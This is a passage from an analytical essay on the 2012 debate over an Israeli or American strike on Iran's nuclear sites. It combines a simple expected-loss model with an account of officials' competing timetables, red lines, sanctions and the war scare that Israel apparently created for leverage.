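If Israel waits, its expected loss is 100(1 − *q*). Striking has a lower expected loss when *q* is below 0.3, which is the strike's chance of success (0.5) minus the harm from the war as a share of the 100 Israel could lose (0.2). If that harm were 50 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to zero and Israel should not strike at all.

Suppose another state has the same stakes, but its strike works with probability 0.7 both now and later. If it strikes now, its expected loss is 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50. If it waits, it faces that loss only if the danger does not pass, so its expected loss is 50(1 − *q*), and it should wait whenever *q* is above zero. This state has the better strike but less reason to use it early, because it can attack later with the same chance of success and may never have to.

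In this example, Israel has reason to attack early because its chance of success falls if it waits. If that chance fell only from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss from a later strike would be 80, and Israel should strike now only if *q* was below 0.125.

An ally can change the result. Let *q* be 0.1, so that Israel, acting alone, would lose 90 by waiting and 70 by striking. Suppose that the United States would strike later with probability *r* if the danger had not passed, that its strike would work with probability 0.7, and that it would cost Israel nothing. Waiting now costs Israel

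0.9 × (100 − 70*r*) = 90 − 63*r*

This falls below 70 once *r* is above about 0.32, so Israel would need only about a one-in-three chance that the Americans would act. If Iran answered an American attack by hitting Israel, at a cost of 20, *r* would have to be above about 0.44.

Governments may still resist relying on an ally in this way. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* suggests that great powers hesitate to trust allies with their long-term security, because alliances are transient and depend heavily on domestic politics and personalities. Israel was far more dependent than a great power, but *Restraining an Ally*, a history of the dispute, describes a similar fear of abandonment, the fear that an ally will not act when needed.

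The model leaves out timing within the window. If Israel knew the exact date on which its strike would stop working, it would do best to wait until just before that date and use the time to learn more. It has a reason to strike earlier only if the chances of success are already falling or the date is uncertain. Barak's estimates of the date kept changing, which made waiting for the last safe moment risky but also weakened the evidence that there was such a moment. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that standard models predict too much war because they assume states know how power will shift, when states have to estimate it.

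The model also assumes fixed probabilities, though Israel could influence them. Threatening to attack might frighten Iran into a deal or make the United States more willing to act, which would raise *q* or *r*. The model counts only harm to Israel, so Iranians killed in an attack, or people elsewhere harmed by the war that followed, do not affect its result. It also assumes that a strike either stops Iran for good or fails completely, which nobody in the 2012 debate thought realistic.

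### How much delay would a strike buy?

If Eitan was right that a strike would gain less than three months, the argument for striking early fails, because it depends on a strike working now. By his own account, he told the cabinet as early as 2006 that Israel could not risk attacking. The air force's estimate of three to five years would support the argument more, but how much depends on what might happen in that time.

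A delay is valuable partly because something, such as a change of government in Tehran, may end the danger before the delay runs out. If the chance of this is one in ten in each year gained, the chance that the danger ends during the delay is 41 percent for five years, 27 percent for three years and under 3 percent for three months. If the strike is also certain to bring the delay, and these figures replace 0.5 in the model, Israel should strike only if *q* is below 0.21 for a five-year delay or 0.07 for a three-year one, and should never strike for a three-month one. This leaves out the value of the safe years themselves, but it shows that the two ends of the air force's range could lead to different decisions.

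Levy reached a similar view in general terms, writing that the benefit of a preventive strike may be too temporary to justify the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. He also quoted Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death".

The most prominent Israeli critic of an attack was Meir Dagan, who led the Mossad until January 2011. Three days before he was due to leave, he called a group of journalists to its headquarters and criticised "the foolish idea" of bombing Iran. He said military force could delay the programme for a limited time but could not halt it completely. He also expected an attack to start a war with Hezbollah and Hamas, and perhaps Syria, in which missiles would fall on Israeli civilians. He said he knew of no solution to that problem.

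Barak had claimed only that a strike would bring a significant delay, so Dagan's first point does not refute him. The question becomes whether the delay would be worth a war, and whether Israel could get a similar delay without one. Dagan thought it could. His strategy combined political pressure, covert action, efforts to block nuclear supplies, sanctions and support for regime change, and he believed it had already set Iran back several times since 2003.

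These methods could only delay Iran too. Three senior military intelligence officers, two of them recently retired, told Bergman that Iran was still making progress despite Dagan's successes. One recalled that in 1979 Mossad agents had blown up, in a French port, equipment meant for Iraq's reactor, and that the damage had been repaired a year later. Bas and Coe also warn that policies meant to delay a nuclear programme may encourage a state to pursue one.

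Still, covert action cost far less than a war, and Israel could repeat it. Barak's best answer to Dagan was that sabotage might slow Iran down without keeping the window for a strike open any longer. Whether that is right depends on what would make Iran's program immune to attack. Breaking centrifuges would slow the growth of a protected enrichment plant, but killing weapon designers would not.

### Would an attack make Iran build a bomb?

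The best-known American exchange on the question appeared in Foreign Affairs in early 2012. Matthew Kroenig (2012), who had advised the Pentagon on Iran strategy until July 2011, argued in *Time to Attack Iran* that the United States should strike. Colin Kahl, another former Pentagon official, replied in *Not Time to Attack Iran*.

Kroenig also argued that the window was closing, because Iran planned to move sensitive work into more secure sites over the coming year, which would leave less time for effective military action. He wrote that the United States should attack immediately if Iran expelled the inspectors, enriched uranium to 90 percent, or installed advanced centrifuges at Fordow. Otherwise, he argued, it would lose its last opportunity to do so.

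Kahl replied that Kroenig could not decide whether to attack now or only after one of these triggers. Kroenig thought the United States had a very good chance of detecting any new secret plant before it started up. If Washington would be warned in time to strike effectively, it did not need to strike beforehand. In the model, the state whose chance of success stays at 0.7 is in the same position.

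Kroenig had one argument for speed that the triggers do not cover. Fordow was not yet operating and held little equipment, so an early attack would not need to destroy it. But enrichment began there just as his article appeared, so this advantage was lost almost immediately.

They also disagreed about how much time was left. Kroenig cited an estimate that Iran could make its first weapon within six months of deciding to. Kahl objected that six months was the time needed to produce the bomb-grade uranium, and that a testable device would take at least a year. Kroenig later answered in the Atlantic Council's *Still Time to Attack Iran* that the longer figure didn't matter, since Iran could move the uranium to a secret location as soon as it had it. He was right that a military strike would have to come before then. But Kahl had also argued, as Joshi later did, that inspectors would notice a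 breakout in time. That warning would help at least a country with bombs that could reach Fordow.

Kroenig expected an American attack to delay Iran's nuclear programme by a few years to a decade, and perhaps to end it. He wrote that "time is a valuable commodity" and noted that Iraq and Syria had not managed to restart their programmes after attacks. Kahl, citing senior American defence officials, put the delay at only a few years. An attack could not remove what Iran's scientists knew, and he expected it to strengthen those in Tehran who wanted a bomb by showing how vulnerable Iran was without one. Iran might also expel the inspectors, which would make a second attempt harder to detect and stop.

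Iraq is the best test of this, and it supports Kahl. *The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran*, another reply to Kroenig, cites research on captured Iraqi documents which found that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor spurred a secret weapons programme at other sites. Ending it took the 1991 Gulf War and then a decade of sanctions and inspections. Syria is a poor comparison for Iran, because Syria's programme was just beginning and had one known facility, while Iran's was already industrial in scale.

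Kroenig's answer was that Iran already appeared fully committed to nuclear weapons and needed no further motivation. This is hard to reconcile with the view, held by both Barak and American officials, that Khamenei had not given the order. If the decision was still open, an attack could help cause the bomb it was meant to prevent. In the numerical model, Israel's strike leaves a 50 percent chance of a nuclear-armed Iran, so attacking makes a bomb more likely than waiting does if *q* is above 0.5.

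Kroenig's strongest remaining argument was that containing a nuclear Iran might require the United States to keep large forces in the region for decades and, if necessary, defend its partners there with nuclear weapons. Powell identifies this as a separate reason for war: a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove it. Kahl replied that a strike would probably be "a prelude to containment, not a substitute for it". Since Iran could rebuild, American forces would have to stay in the Gulf, ready to attack again. If Kahl was right, Kroenig could not count avoiding containment as a benefit of the strike.

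*The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran* also argues that Kroenig contradicts himself, because he expected Iran's leaders to respond mildly to an attack if Washington warned them against serious retaliation, yet thought them too dangerous to contain once they had a bomb. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kroenig did not expect Iran to start a nuclear war deliberately. He feared that a crisis could get out of control, and that Iran could use its weapons to limit what the United States did in the region. Even cautious leaders could limit the United States in this way, and the result would be the kind of unfavourable peace that Fearon's theory describes.

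Kroenig also wanted the United States to strike so that Israel would not, because he thought an Israeli attack would be much less likely to succeed and would have far more devastating consequences. A reader could therefore accept his case for an American strike and still oppose an Israeli one.

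## Why did Washington and Jerusalem disagree?

Barack Obama and Israel's leaders both wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb. In an interview with the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg on 29 February 2012, Obama rejected the idea of letting Iran get one and then containing it (White House, *Interview of the President by Jeff Goldberg*, 2012). He expected four or five other Middle Eastern countries to start weapons programmes in response, and he feared that a weapon might reach terrorists or make Iran's proxies bolder. Barak had given Bergman much the same reasons a month earlier. The two governments disagreed about how long they could wait, what Iran would have to do before they attacked, how much warning they would have, and whether Israel could rely on the United States to act.

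### Two timetables

Bergman estimated in late January 2012 that Israel's window would close in nine months, in late October, and the American one in fifteen, in late April 2013. Israel's date fell less than two weeks before the American presidential election. If Israel had not acted by then, only the United States could, and it would have about six months left. A senior Israeli security source told Bergman that this was little extra time, since the Americans had only "about six to nine months more than we do".

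Leon Panetta thought the United States could strike Iran much harder than Israel could. *Restraining an Ally* reports that he told Barak Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch" and "take out Fordow". Netanyahu accepted that their capabilities differed. In March he contrasted an American clock with an Israeli one, and said that "America is big and far away", while Israel was smaller and nearer.

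Israeli intelligence was less sure that an American strike would be decisive. Bergman wrote that the Americans had fifteen months to act, six more than Israel, because of their superior firepower. But in the same article he reported an Israeli estimate that Fordow was too deep for even the most advanced American bombs. If that estimate was right, the extra six months had to come from doing more damage at other sites, or from disabling Fordow without reaching the centrifuges. Bergman did not reconcile the two claims.

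American military planners told the Washington Post in February that they were increasingly confident they could seriously damage Fordow, and that they could disable it without reaching its deepest halls. Other officials expected the new bombs to wreck its equipment and probably set Iran back by years. One argued that "by reducing the entrances to rubble, you've effectively entombed the site". Emptywheel's *Iran Moves Toward Opening Parchin to IAEA* (2012), a blog post that quotes the article at length, notes that Iran's civil-defence chief had called the site "impregnable".

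Rafi Eitan had dismissed an Israeli attack on the grounds that Iran would soon rebuild the entrances. Blocking entrances is more useful to an attacker that can return and block them again. The United States could plan for a campaign of several days and repeat it later, while Israel had limited air power, no aircraft carriers and about a thousand miles to cover.

The planners' confidence warranted caution. They were anonymous, and their remarks appeared just before Netanyahu and Barak visited the United States, when Washington wanted to persuade Israel that it could wait. Unredacted also pointed out that Panetta had said in January that the United States was still "trying to develop" a better bomb for the deepest bunkers.

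Barak eventually accepted that the United States had a real military option. He later wrote that for the first two years of Israel's preparations the United States "was no more ready" than Israel, and that its plan was so clearly going to lead to a wider war that probably no president would have approved it. But by 2012, he wrote, it had "high-precision heavy munitions we couldn't dream of". Panetta recalled showing Barak what the new weapon could do.

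It was also unclear how long the American advantage would last. In August 2012 an Israeli newspaper reported that the American plan, which Panetta had discussed in Israel days before, allowed for an attack in about a year and a half. That would have been early 2014, about ten months after the American window was supposed to close. If the report was accurate, planners in Washington did not accept the fifteen-month estimate.

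American policy may have helped keep Israel's window for a strike shorter than America's. In May 2008 Israel asked the Bush administration for several kinds of weapons, and Defence Secretary Robert Gates recommended refusing them all. He thought that supplying any would signal support for an Israeli attack and hand over "the initiative regarding U.S. vital national interests to a foreign power". Gates wanted to limit Israel's ability to act alone, and four years later Israel's limited ability was its main reason for thinking it had to hurry.

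### Capability or breakout

Israel had less time, so it drew its line earlier. In his Herzliya speech of February 2012, Barak said the dividing line might be the point at which dispersal and protection "would make a physical strike impractical", rather than Iran's decision to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a weapon. Israel's threshold, then, was a protected capability to produce a bomb quickly, while Obama's was breakout, an actual attempt to produce one.

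Panetta gave the American position on television in January. He said Iran was trying to develop a nuclear capability but not yet a weapon, and that "our red line to Iran is to not develop a nuclear weapon", according to CBS News' *Panetta: Iran cannot develop nukes, block strait*. The newspaper Iran Times called this a big step back, because the United States had demanded for years that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

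Israeli officials had noticed a similar retreat. They told Bergman that the Obama administration had moved from "threshold prevention", or stopping Iran from gaining the ability to make a nuclear weapon, to "weapons prevention", or stopping it from assembling one. A senior Israeli intelligence source could understand planning to attack soon, or even praying for more faulty centrifuges, but not planning to stop the Iranians "after they are already there".

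The American plan suits a state that can still strike once a breakout has begun, and it gives the other side's leader a reason not to order a bomb. Obama thought this was the only route to a lasting solution. He told Goldberg that, without constant military intervention, countries had given up nuclear weapons only when they chose to, as Libya and South Africa had. Panetta had said in December that a strike would set Iran back by a year or two at best, according to the Stars and Stripes report *Panetta: US would stop Iran from getting a nuke*. The Israeli air force expected a delay of three to five years.

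Waiting for a breakout before striking protects a state only if it can still strike effectively then, or if another state acts for it. Israel expected to lose its ability to strike the buried sites effectively before the United States did, and the two governments disagreed about the threshold largely for that reason. Israel could have accepted Obama's line at much less risk if it had owned the American bombs and bombers.

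That line was also less precise than it sounded. Panetta told a House subcommittee that the red line was Iran's decision to proceed with a weapon, according to the military news service DVIDS. In a later interview, Obama described the American interest as stopping Iran from possessing a bomb, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'Netanyahu among Obama's deepest disappointments concerning Mideast leaders'*. Panetta estimated that these two events would be about a year apart, and that Iran would need another one to two years to put a warhead on a long-range missile, Iran Times reported.

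In 2016 Obama said he would have attacked Iran's nuclear sites "if I saw them break out", according to Ynetnews. But he added that what counted as getting the bomb was "entirely situational", and that he had argued with Netanyahu about this. An Israeli minister who wanted to rely on the American line in 2012 could not have known how far Iran would have to go before the United States attacked.

### What American intelligence said in 2012

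A threshold at breakout is useful only if someone detects the breakout in time. On 31 January 2012, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence the American agencies' view that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon if its leaders, and specifically Khamenei, chose to (*Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 2012). Clapper said Khamenei would weigh the costs and benefits, and "we don't believe he's made that decision yet".

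Clapper's written statement was more guarded about the future. The agencies judged that Iran was "keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons", but did not know whether it would eventually build them. Since Iran had the technical capacity, the central issue was its political will. Thielmann, in *U.S. Intelligence Assessment of Iran's Nuclear Program*, noted that these judgements had barely changed since the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, which found with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003.

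Israel agreed on the main point, since Barak also said that Khamenei had not given the order. Obama told Goldberg that the two countries shared assessments of how quickly Iran could become able to break out, but that Israel "feels more vulnerable". The two governments had been further apart a few years earlier. In November 2009, after Israeli intelligence projected that Iran would have a complete nuclear arsenal by 2012, a senior American official wrote that it was unclear whether the Israelis believed this or were "using worst-case estimates to raise greater urgency". Bergman, who quotes the message, reported that American agencies had since moved closer to Israel's view.

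Some of the apparent disagreements arose because the two sides were measuring different things. Moshe Ya'alon, Israel's minister of strategic affairs, told Bergman in January 2012 that Iran was months away from a military nuclear capability. Panetta said at about the same time that a bomb was about a year away. Ya'alon was estimating when Iran would be able to build a weapon, while Panetta was estimating how long Iran would take to build one after deciding to do so. Panetta's estimate need not shrink as time passed, because the year would begin only when Iran made that decision. In March 2013 Obama still thought that a weapon would take Iran "over a year or so", according to the United States Institute of Peace.

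Obama was confident that the United States would have plenty of warning. In the published version of his interview with Goldberg, quoted by the blog LobeLog, he said that Iran could not obtain a weapon without giving the United States "a pretty long lead time in which we will know" that it was trying. The White House transcript has "before we know" instead, which would mean that the United States might not find out for a long time. The published wording fits the rest of his argument, so the transcript probably records a slip.

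The agencies gave their clearest public account of what they would look for when Senator Olympia Snowe asked Clapper, "What will be our red line?" He said that enrichment to 90 percent would be a key indicator, and that there were others he would not discuss in public. CIA director David Petraeus agreed, calling such enrichment a "tell-tale indicator", and noted that IAEA inspectors were monitoring Iran's sites continuously.

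But enrichment to 90 percent is a late sign of a breakout, since most of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent. If this was the first clear evidence, the Americans would learn of the breakout when Iran had almost finished enriching and could soon move the uranium elsewhere, as Kroenig had warned.

The inspectors also covered only the sites they knew about. Panetta qualified his estimate of a year by saying Iran might be quicker if it had "a hidden facility somewhere", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mr. Panetta's New Hard Line*.

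Intelligence agencies had a mixed record of finding Iran's hidden nuclear work. The American official Robert Einhorn told Bergman in 2003 that the United States and Israel had spent years watching Russia's nuclear dealings with Iran, and had discovered "only very belatedly" that Iran had made its great advance through the network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. But Western agencies found both Natanz and Fordow before either plant began enriching. This gave some reason to expect, though no guarantee, that they would find another large plant in time. The United States could tolerate that uncertainty more easily than Israel because it was farther from Iran and had more ways to respond to a late warning.

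### Entrapment and abandonment

Even a timely warning would help Israel only if the United States then acted. Panetta later wrote that Israel had to trust the Americans not to flinch "even if the graver threat was not to the United States but to Israel". He acknowledged that this was "a lot of trust to place in an ally", however close.

Barak did not think any president could earn that trust. "There are no future contracts in statesmanship," he recalled telling Obama in 2012. A president could not commit to what he would do in a year or two, Barak argued, because he would have to weigh the situation at that time with American interests in mind. Barak called stopping Iran a "vital interest" for Israel but only "an important interest" for the United States.

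Fearon described this kind of commitment problem between enemies, but here it arises between allies. Obama could have been sincere in 2012 and still have found good reasons not to attack in 2013. He might also have lost the 2012 election.

Scholars of alliances call Israel's worry the fear of abandonment. American officials often expressed the opposite fear, entrapment, which is the fear of being dragged into an ally's war. Panetta warned in January that an Israeli strike could lead Iran to retaliate against American forces in the region, the Associated Press (2012) reported. In March he told American troops that, if Israel attacked, "we could be engaged sooner than any of us want". The former CIA director Michael Hayden said that many in government would suspect Israel of bombing Iran "to put us at war with Iran", not to destroy its nuclear programme.

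Barak later gave some support to that suspicion. He said a confidant of Netanyahu's sounded him out in the summer of 2012 about striking Iran two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel "compelled to support Israel's action". Barak described this as "setting a political trap for the president". His account shows that someone close to Netanyahu considered the idea, but not that Netanyahu adopted it.

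*Restraining an Ally* cites Michael Beckley's study of U.S. alliances, which found that entrapment was rare, partly because Washington usually dictates the terms. But leaders still worry that they will be the exception.

Each government's precautions made the other more suspicious. When Panetta asked for two weeks' notice of an Israeli attack, Barak refused to promise even 24 hours, though he did promise enough warning to avoid endangering American soldiers. Longer notice would have given Washington time to stop the attack, but the refusal left American officials fearing that Israel might attack first and leave them to deal with the consequences.

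Israel and the United States had faced this problem before. Bergman showed Barak the minutes of a meeting in May 1967 where Meir Amit, then head of the Mossad, argued for attacking Egypt. John Hadden, the CIA's chief in Tel Aviv, warned him that the United States would send forces to defend the country attacked, and said, "Do not surprise us." Amit then flew to Washington, came home believing he had "a flickering green light", and Israel went to war. Barak rejected the comparison, saying that relations were now far closer and involved "no threats, no recriminations".

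An explicit American promise to attack might have reassured Israel, but it would have reduced Obama's freedom to decide. In September 2012 Netanyahu openly asked him to set a red line for Iran. The administration refused, saying the president needed "decision-making room", and Panetta complained that red lines "are used to try to put people in a corner". Netanyahu wanted Obama constrained in this way so that he could not abandon Israel.

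Obama had told Goldberg, "I don't bluff." Barak privately wondered whether that was a bluff too. He later wrote that he knew from senior administration officials that an American strike was "extremely unlikely". If he believed this in 2012, he had reason to doubt that waiting was safe, since even in the earlier numerical example Israel needed about a one-in-three chance of American action to justify waiting.

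Israel also stood to lose influence. Israeli officials believed that without a credible military option, Israel "would no longer be an actor" in the dispute with Iran, and Washington would have less reason to consider its interests. Israel could therefore want to preserve that option even if it trusted Obama and never meant to attack.

### Divisions within each country

Many of the strongest opponents of an Israeli strike were Israeli. Gabi Ashkenazi, a former chief of staff of the armed forces, shared Dagan's view that the threat was less imminent than Netanyahu and Barak suggested, and that an attack would be catastrophic. Yuval Diskin, a former head of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, also opposed a strike. Other senior military figures told Bergman that a strike was unnecessary or would be ineffective at that stage.

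In July 2012 the newspaper Yediot Aharonot reported that Israel's military and security chiefs unanimously opposed a strike. "Unanimously" may be too strong, because the report cited "sources in the United States" at a time when the Obama administration was trying to publicise the chiefs' opposition. But the opposition was real, and Barak later said he and Netanyahu had known that some of the chiefs were talking to their American counterparts daily.

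These critics gave the same advice but rejected Barak's argument for different reasons. Some thought Israel still had time because the threat was not yet imminent. Eitan thought Israel's window had in effect already closed, because the air force could not do significant damage. He also said Israeli civilians were unprepared for even two missiles a day falling on Tel Aviv.

Barak answered that the decision belonged to the ministers. He told Bergman that when the military command looked up, it saw him and Netanyahu, but "when we look up, we see nothing but the sky above us". That explains why elected leaders should decide, but it does not address the officers' doubts about whether an attack would work.

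Israelis also disagreed about whether to trust Obama. Israel's president, Shimon Peres, said in August that after talking to Obama he was convinced Israel could rely on him. "It's clear to us that we can't do it alone," he said.

Some Americans accepted Israel's timetable or its threshold. Kroenig told Bergman that Israel was right about the pace of Iran's nuclear development and that the next year would be critical. The Hudson Institute's *Iran Ain't Japan* criticised Panetta for drawing the line at a weapon, and argued that the administration's confusion encouraged those who wanted to whitewash Iran's ambitions. At the hearing where Clapper testified, the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, said that by most timelines she had heard, 2012 would be "a critical year" for preventing an Iranian bomb.

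People who agreed about the timetable still disagreed about what to do. Kroenig wanted the United States to carry out the attack itself, while Feinstein called for the IAEA to have complete access to Iran's nuclear sites and to publish its findings.

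## What did the argument achieve, and why was there no strike in 2012?

By the end of 2012 Israel had not attacked Iran, and Obama had not set the red line that Netanyahu wanted. But Iran faced much heavier sanctions than when Barak first spoke of a zone of immunity, the United States had a better bomb, and American officials were moving towards direct talks with Tehran. Participants still disagree about how much of this Israel's threats caused, and whether Netanyahu and Barak ever meant to carry them out.

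The most detailed account is *Restraining an Ally*, published in 2018 by the political scientist Daniel Sobelman. He used press reports, memoirs and other open sources, and interviewed former Israeli and American officials, including Barak, Panetta and William Burns, who was deputy secretary of state in 2012. Most spoke to him four to six years after the events, and several had reputations to protect.

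### The war scare

Sobelman argues that Israel deliberately created a war scare to gain leverage over the United States. Israel had little direct leverage over Iran, so it tried to get the United States to use American leverage instead. It wanted sanctions that would cripple Iran's energy and financial sectors, and a credible public American threat of force. For years Israeli governments had described Iran as a problem for the world to solve, but from October 2011 Netanyahu and Barak signaled that Israel might soon attack alone.

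Some of the evidence is military. In 2011 Netanyahu told the Mossad and the armed forces to be ready to strike within 15 days. Late that year, American intelligence reportedly saw Israeli aircraft enter and leave Iranian airspace, apparently rehearsing a commando raid, and the United States sent a second aircraft carrier to the region. Barak told Sobelman that Israel had assumed the Americans were watching. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, thought Netanyahu's order might have been a signal to the United States "to do something".

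Exercises alone had not caused such alarm before. In June 2008 more than a hundred Israeli aircraft flew to Greece and back, about the distance from Israel to Natanz. American officials took this as a message, but they did not expect an imminent attack because Israel was still saying that diplomacy came first. In 2011 Israel stopped giving that reassurance, and Barak gave a reason to act soon. Israel's preparations also went further that year, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of his argument. But it suggests that Israel's statements mattered as well as its air force's actions.

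Israel also sent different messages to different audiences. In January 2012 Barak told Panetta that Israel was calling off a joint exercise planned for that spring, and that he could not in good conscience hide Israel's discussions of a strike. The Israeli public heard that the two governments had postponed the exercise together, partly to save money. Two days later Barak told army radio that a decision to attack was "very far off". In his 2018 memoir, excerpted in Tablet magazine, Barak instead writes that he asked Panetta for the delay without saying why, and assumed Panetta understood.

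Within Israel, Netanyahu and Barak kept their intentions almost entirely to themselves. They made cabinet ministers sign an extra secrecy pledge that barred even off-the-record briefings. The national security adviser Yaakov Amidror later said that nothing leaked because "the ministers knew nothing". The press still discussed a possible strike widely, and one well-connected Israeli military analyst wrote in November 2011 that the government had started the debate itself. James Clapper suspected that Israel had planted Bergman's New York Times article, which predicted a strike in 2012. He told Sobelman that the Israelis "play us like a fiddle", but he offered no proof that they had planted the article.

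Most of Obama's senior advisers took the threat seriously. Gary Samore, who coordinated White House policy on weapons of mass destruction, said the exception was Vice President Joe Biden, "who thought it was all a big bluff".

### Sanctions, and how much credit Israel deserves

On 1 November 2011 Barak called for sanctions on Iran's central bank and its oil trade. The US Treasury had held such measures in reserve because officials feared they would drive up oil prices while Western economies were weak. About a month later the Senate voted for them unanimously, over White House objections, and they became law that December as part of a defence bill. The European Union soon added an oil embargo. In March 2012 SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, disconnected Iranian banks. Iran's crude oil exports eventually fell by 60 percent from their pre-2011 level.

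Netanyahu attributed Iran's isolation to Israel's "projection of genuine resolve". Burns, however, told Sobelman that Obama would have imposed the sanctions anyway, but that without Israel's campaign "maybe it would have taken another year or so".

Other evidence supports the view that heavier sanctions were already on the way. A UN resolution of June 2010 had noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, which provided a basis for the European embargo, and the Treasury was gradually tightening financial pressure. But a year's delay would still have mattered, because sanctions imposed in December 2012 would have come after the date Barak gave for the zone of immunity. Israel would have had to choose between striking and waiting before the sanctions had begun to work.

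Burns's estimate of a year also covers everything Israel did, much of which had little to do with the air force. He named both the fear of a strike and the political pressure in Washington, where Israel lobbied hard. A Congress so sympathetic to Israel might have voted for sanctions without any war scare. Robert Menendez, one of the senators behind the sanctions, did argue from a deadline. He said in December 2011 that "the clock is ticking" and cited published reports that gave "about a year". But he meant the time until Iran had a weapon, not Barak's deadline, after which Israel could no longer usefully attack.

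The threat of a strike probably did more to persuade other countries to comply. Burns said American diplomats used it with Russia, China, India and the Europeans, who had no short-term economic reason to buy less Iranian oil. Daniel Shapiro, the American ambassador to Israel, recalled the pitch as "let's show them that there's a better way", and thought it had worked on the Chinese. Nobody in Beijing has confirmed these American accounts, but they are plausible because American diplomats could warn of an Israeli attack without threatening anyone themselves.

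None of this stopped Iran from enriching uranium in 2012. Fordow kept growing as the sanctions took effect. Netanyahu told the UN that September that the sanctions had hurt Iran's economy but had not stopped its nuclear programme.

### Words, bombs and talks

Israel got part of the commitment it wanted from Obama. In early March 2012 the Atlantic published an interview in which he said "I don't bluff", and two days later he told the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC that his options included military action. Panetta later described both statements as "carefully crafted" to assure the Israelis that the United States would not abandon them. According to Sobelman, they were the most explicit references to force Obama ever made, but they still left him free to decide whether to use it.

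Sobelman also credits the campaign with faster work on the MOP. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu was close to attacking Iran in 2012 despite Obama*, which summarises a 2019 New York Times investigation, Panetta showed Barak a secret video of the bomb destroying a replica of Fordow. But Barak writes in his memoir that the American effort took place under Panetta's predecessor, Gates, as well as under Panetta, and the Pentagon had already bought some of the bombs by January 2012. Israel may have sped up the improvements, but the United States would have had the weapon anyway. The bomb also made it safer for Israel to wait, provided that Israel trusted Obama to use it.

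The argument also affected diplomacy, in a way Netanyahu did not want. Senator John Kerry had been passing messages to Tehran through Oman during 2011 and the first half of 2012. Burns, who later helped to start the secret talks, said that Israel's apparent preparations "accelerated the interest of the administration" in them, because war seemed to be getting closer. A permanent direct channel opened in March 2013 and led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which Netanyahu denounced as a "historic mistake". Dagan, the former Mossad chief, blamed Netanyahu for the deal, arguing that he had made the Americans look for an agreement by signalling an attack. Obama had proposed direct talks to Khamenei in 2009, so here too Israel probably hastened something he already wanted.

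### How the crisis ebbed

The Obama administration worked as hard to restrain Israel as to pressure Iran. Samore said that stopping an Israeli attack became in some ways "the more immediate objective than stopping Iran". The administration did this partly by sending senior Americans to Israel, about every two weeks by his account, because Israel could hardly launch a war while the vice president or General Dempsey was on the way. Shapiro told Sobelman that this gained the administration "three weeks at a time".

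American officials also made clear that Israel would be on its own. Dempsey said in August that he did not want to be "complicit" if Israel attacked. That month the newspaper Yediot Aharonot reported that Saudi Arabia had warned, through Washington, that it would intercept Israeli aircraft on their way to Iran. In September it reported that the United States had told Iran it would not back an Israeli strike as long as Iran left American interests in the Gulf alone.

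Meanwhile, Iran had made the matter less urgent by turning part of its 20 percent enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Thielmann estimated in *Iran's 20% Enriched Uranium Stockpile* that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within a month if it started with about 225 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, but would need half a year if it started from 3.5 percent.

BICOM, a pro-Israel research group in London, put production at about 15 kilograms a month. At that rate, if Iran had kept all 189.4 kilograms it had produced by August, it would have needed

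(225 − 189.4) / 15 ≈ 2.4 months

to reach 225 kilograms, which it would have done in early November, at the time of the American election. Starting from the 91.4 kilograms left after conversion, it needed about nine months, until May 2013. The timing fits Barak's remark in October that the crisis would otherwise have come to a head before the election, although these figures give a delay of only six and a half months, less than he claimed.

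Why Iran converted the uranium is unclear. *Iran Steps Back From Bomb*, in The Forward, reports three possible explanations from Barak. Iran might have been deterred by talk of an Israeli or American attack, it might have wanted to get past the American election without a crisis, or it might have wanted to show the IAEA that it was keeping its commitments. If the first is right, the talk of an attack had some effect on Iran itself, and so gave Israel a reason not to attack. But Barak did not choose between the explanations, and Iran had said from the start that the uranium was for reactor fuel.

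Barak had changed his position by then. If he was Haaretz's "decision-maker", he was still arguing for haste in August. In September, according to several accounts that Sobelman cites, Barak met Obama's confidant Rahm Emanuel and told him, without Netanyahu's knowledge, that he no longer favoured a strike. Netanyahu then accused Barak of conspiring with the Obama administration, as Allison and Feldman (2012) recount in *Why Netanyahu Backed Down*. Sobelman thinks that the message to Emanuel left Israel's threat with almost no credibility in Washington.

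On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the relevant question was at what stage "we can no longer stop Iran from getting the bomb". Barak had been asking the same question for almost a year, but Netanyahu answered it differently. He said Iran could make a nuclear detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that other countries might never find, so enrichment was the last stage they could reliably see and attack. He held up a drawing of a bomb and drew his red line at the point where Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one weapon. He said Iran would get there "by next spring, at most by next summer".

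Outsiders could check this line, as they could Barak's terms of April. Netanyahu pointed out that anyone could follow Iran's progress towards it in the IAEA's reports. Iran had not yet crossed it, and could avoid doing so by converting uranium or sending it abroad. The line had little to do with Fordow's depth. Netanyahu called Iran's enrichment plants "still vulnerable" weeks before the date on which Bergman had expected Israel's window to close. He did not say whether he meant vulnerable to Israeli or American bombs, and the claim would be easier to defend if he meant American ones.

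The speech moved the deadline into 2013, and Allison and Feldman wrote that it ended speculation about an Israeli attack before the American election.

### A plan that failed, or a bluff?

According to Barak, he and Netanyahu wanted to be able to strike, but other people stopped them. In August 2015, Israel's Channel 2 broadcast recordings of interviews he had given to his biographers, in which he described three failed attempts, one in each year from 2010 to 2012. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had tried to stop the broadcast, but his memoir later told much the same story.

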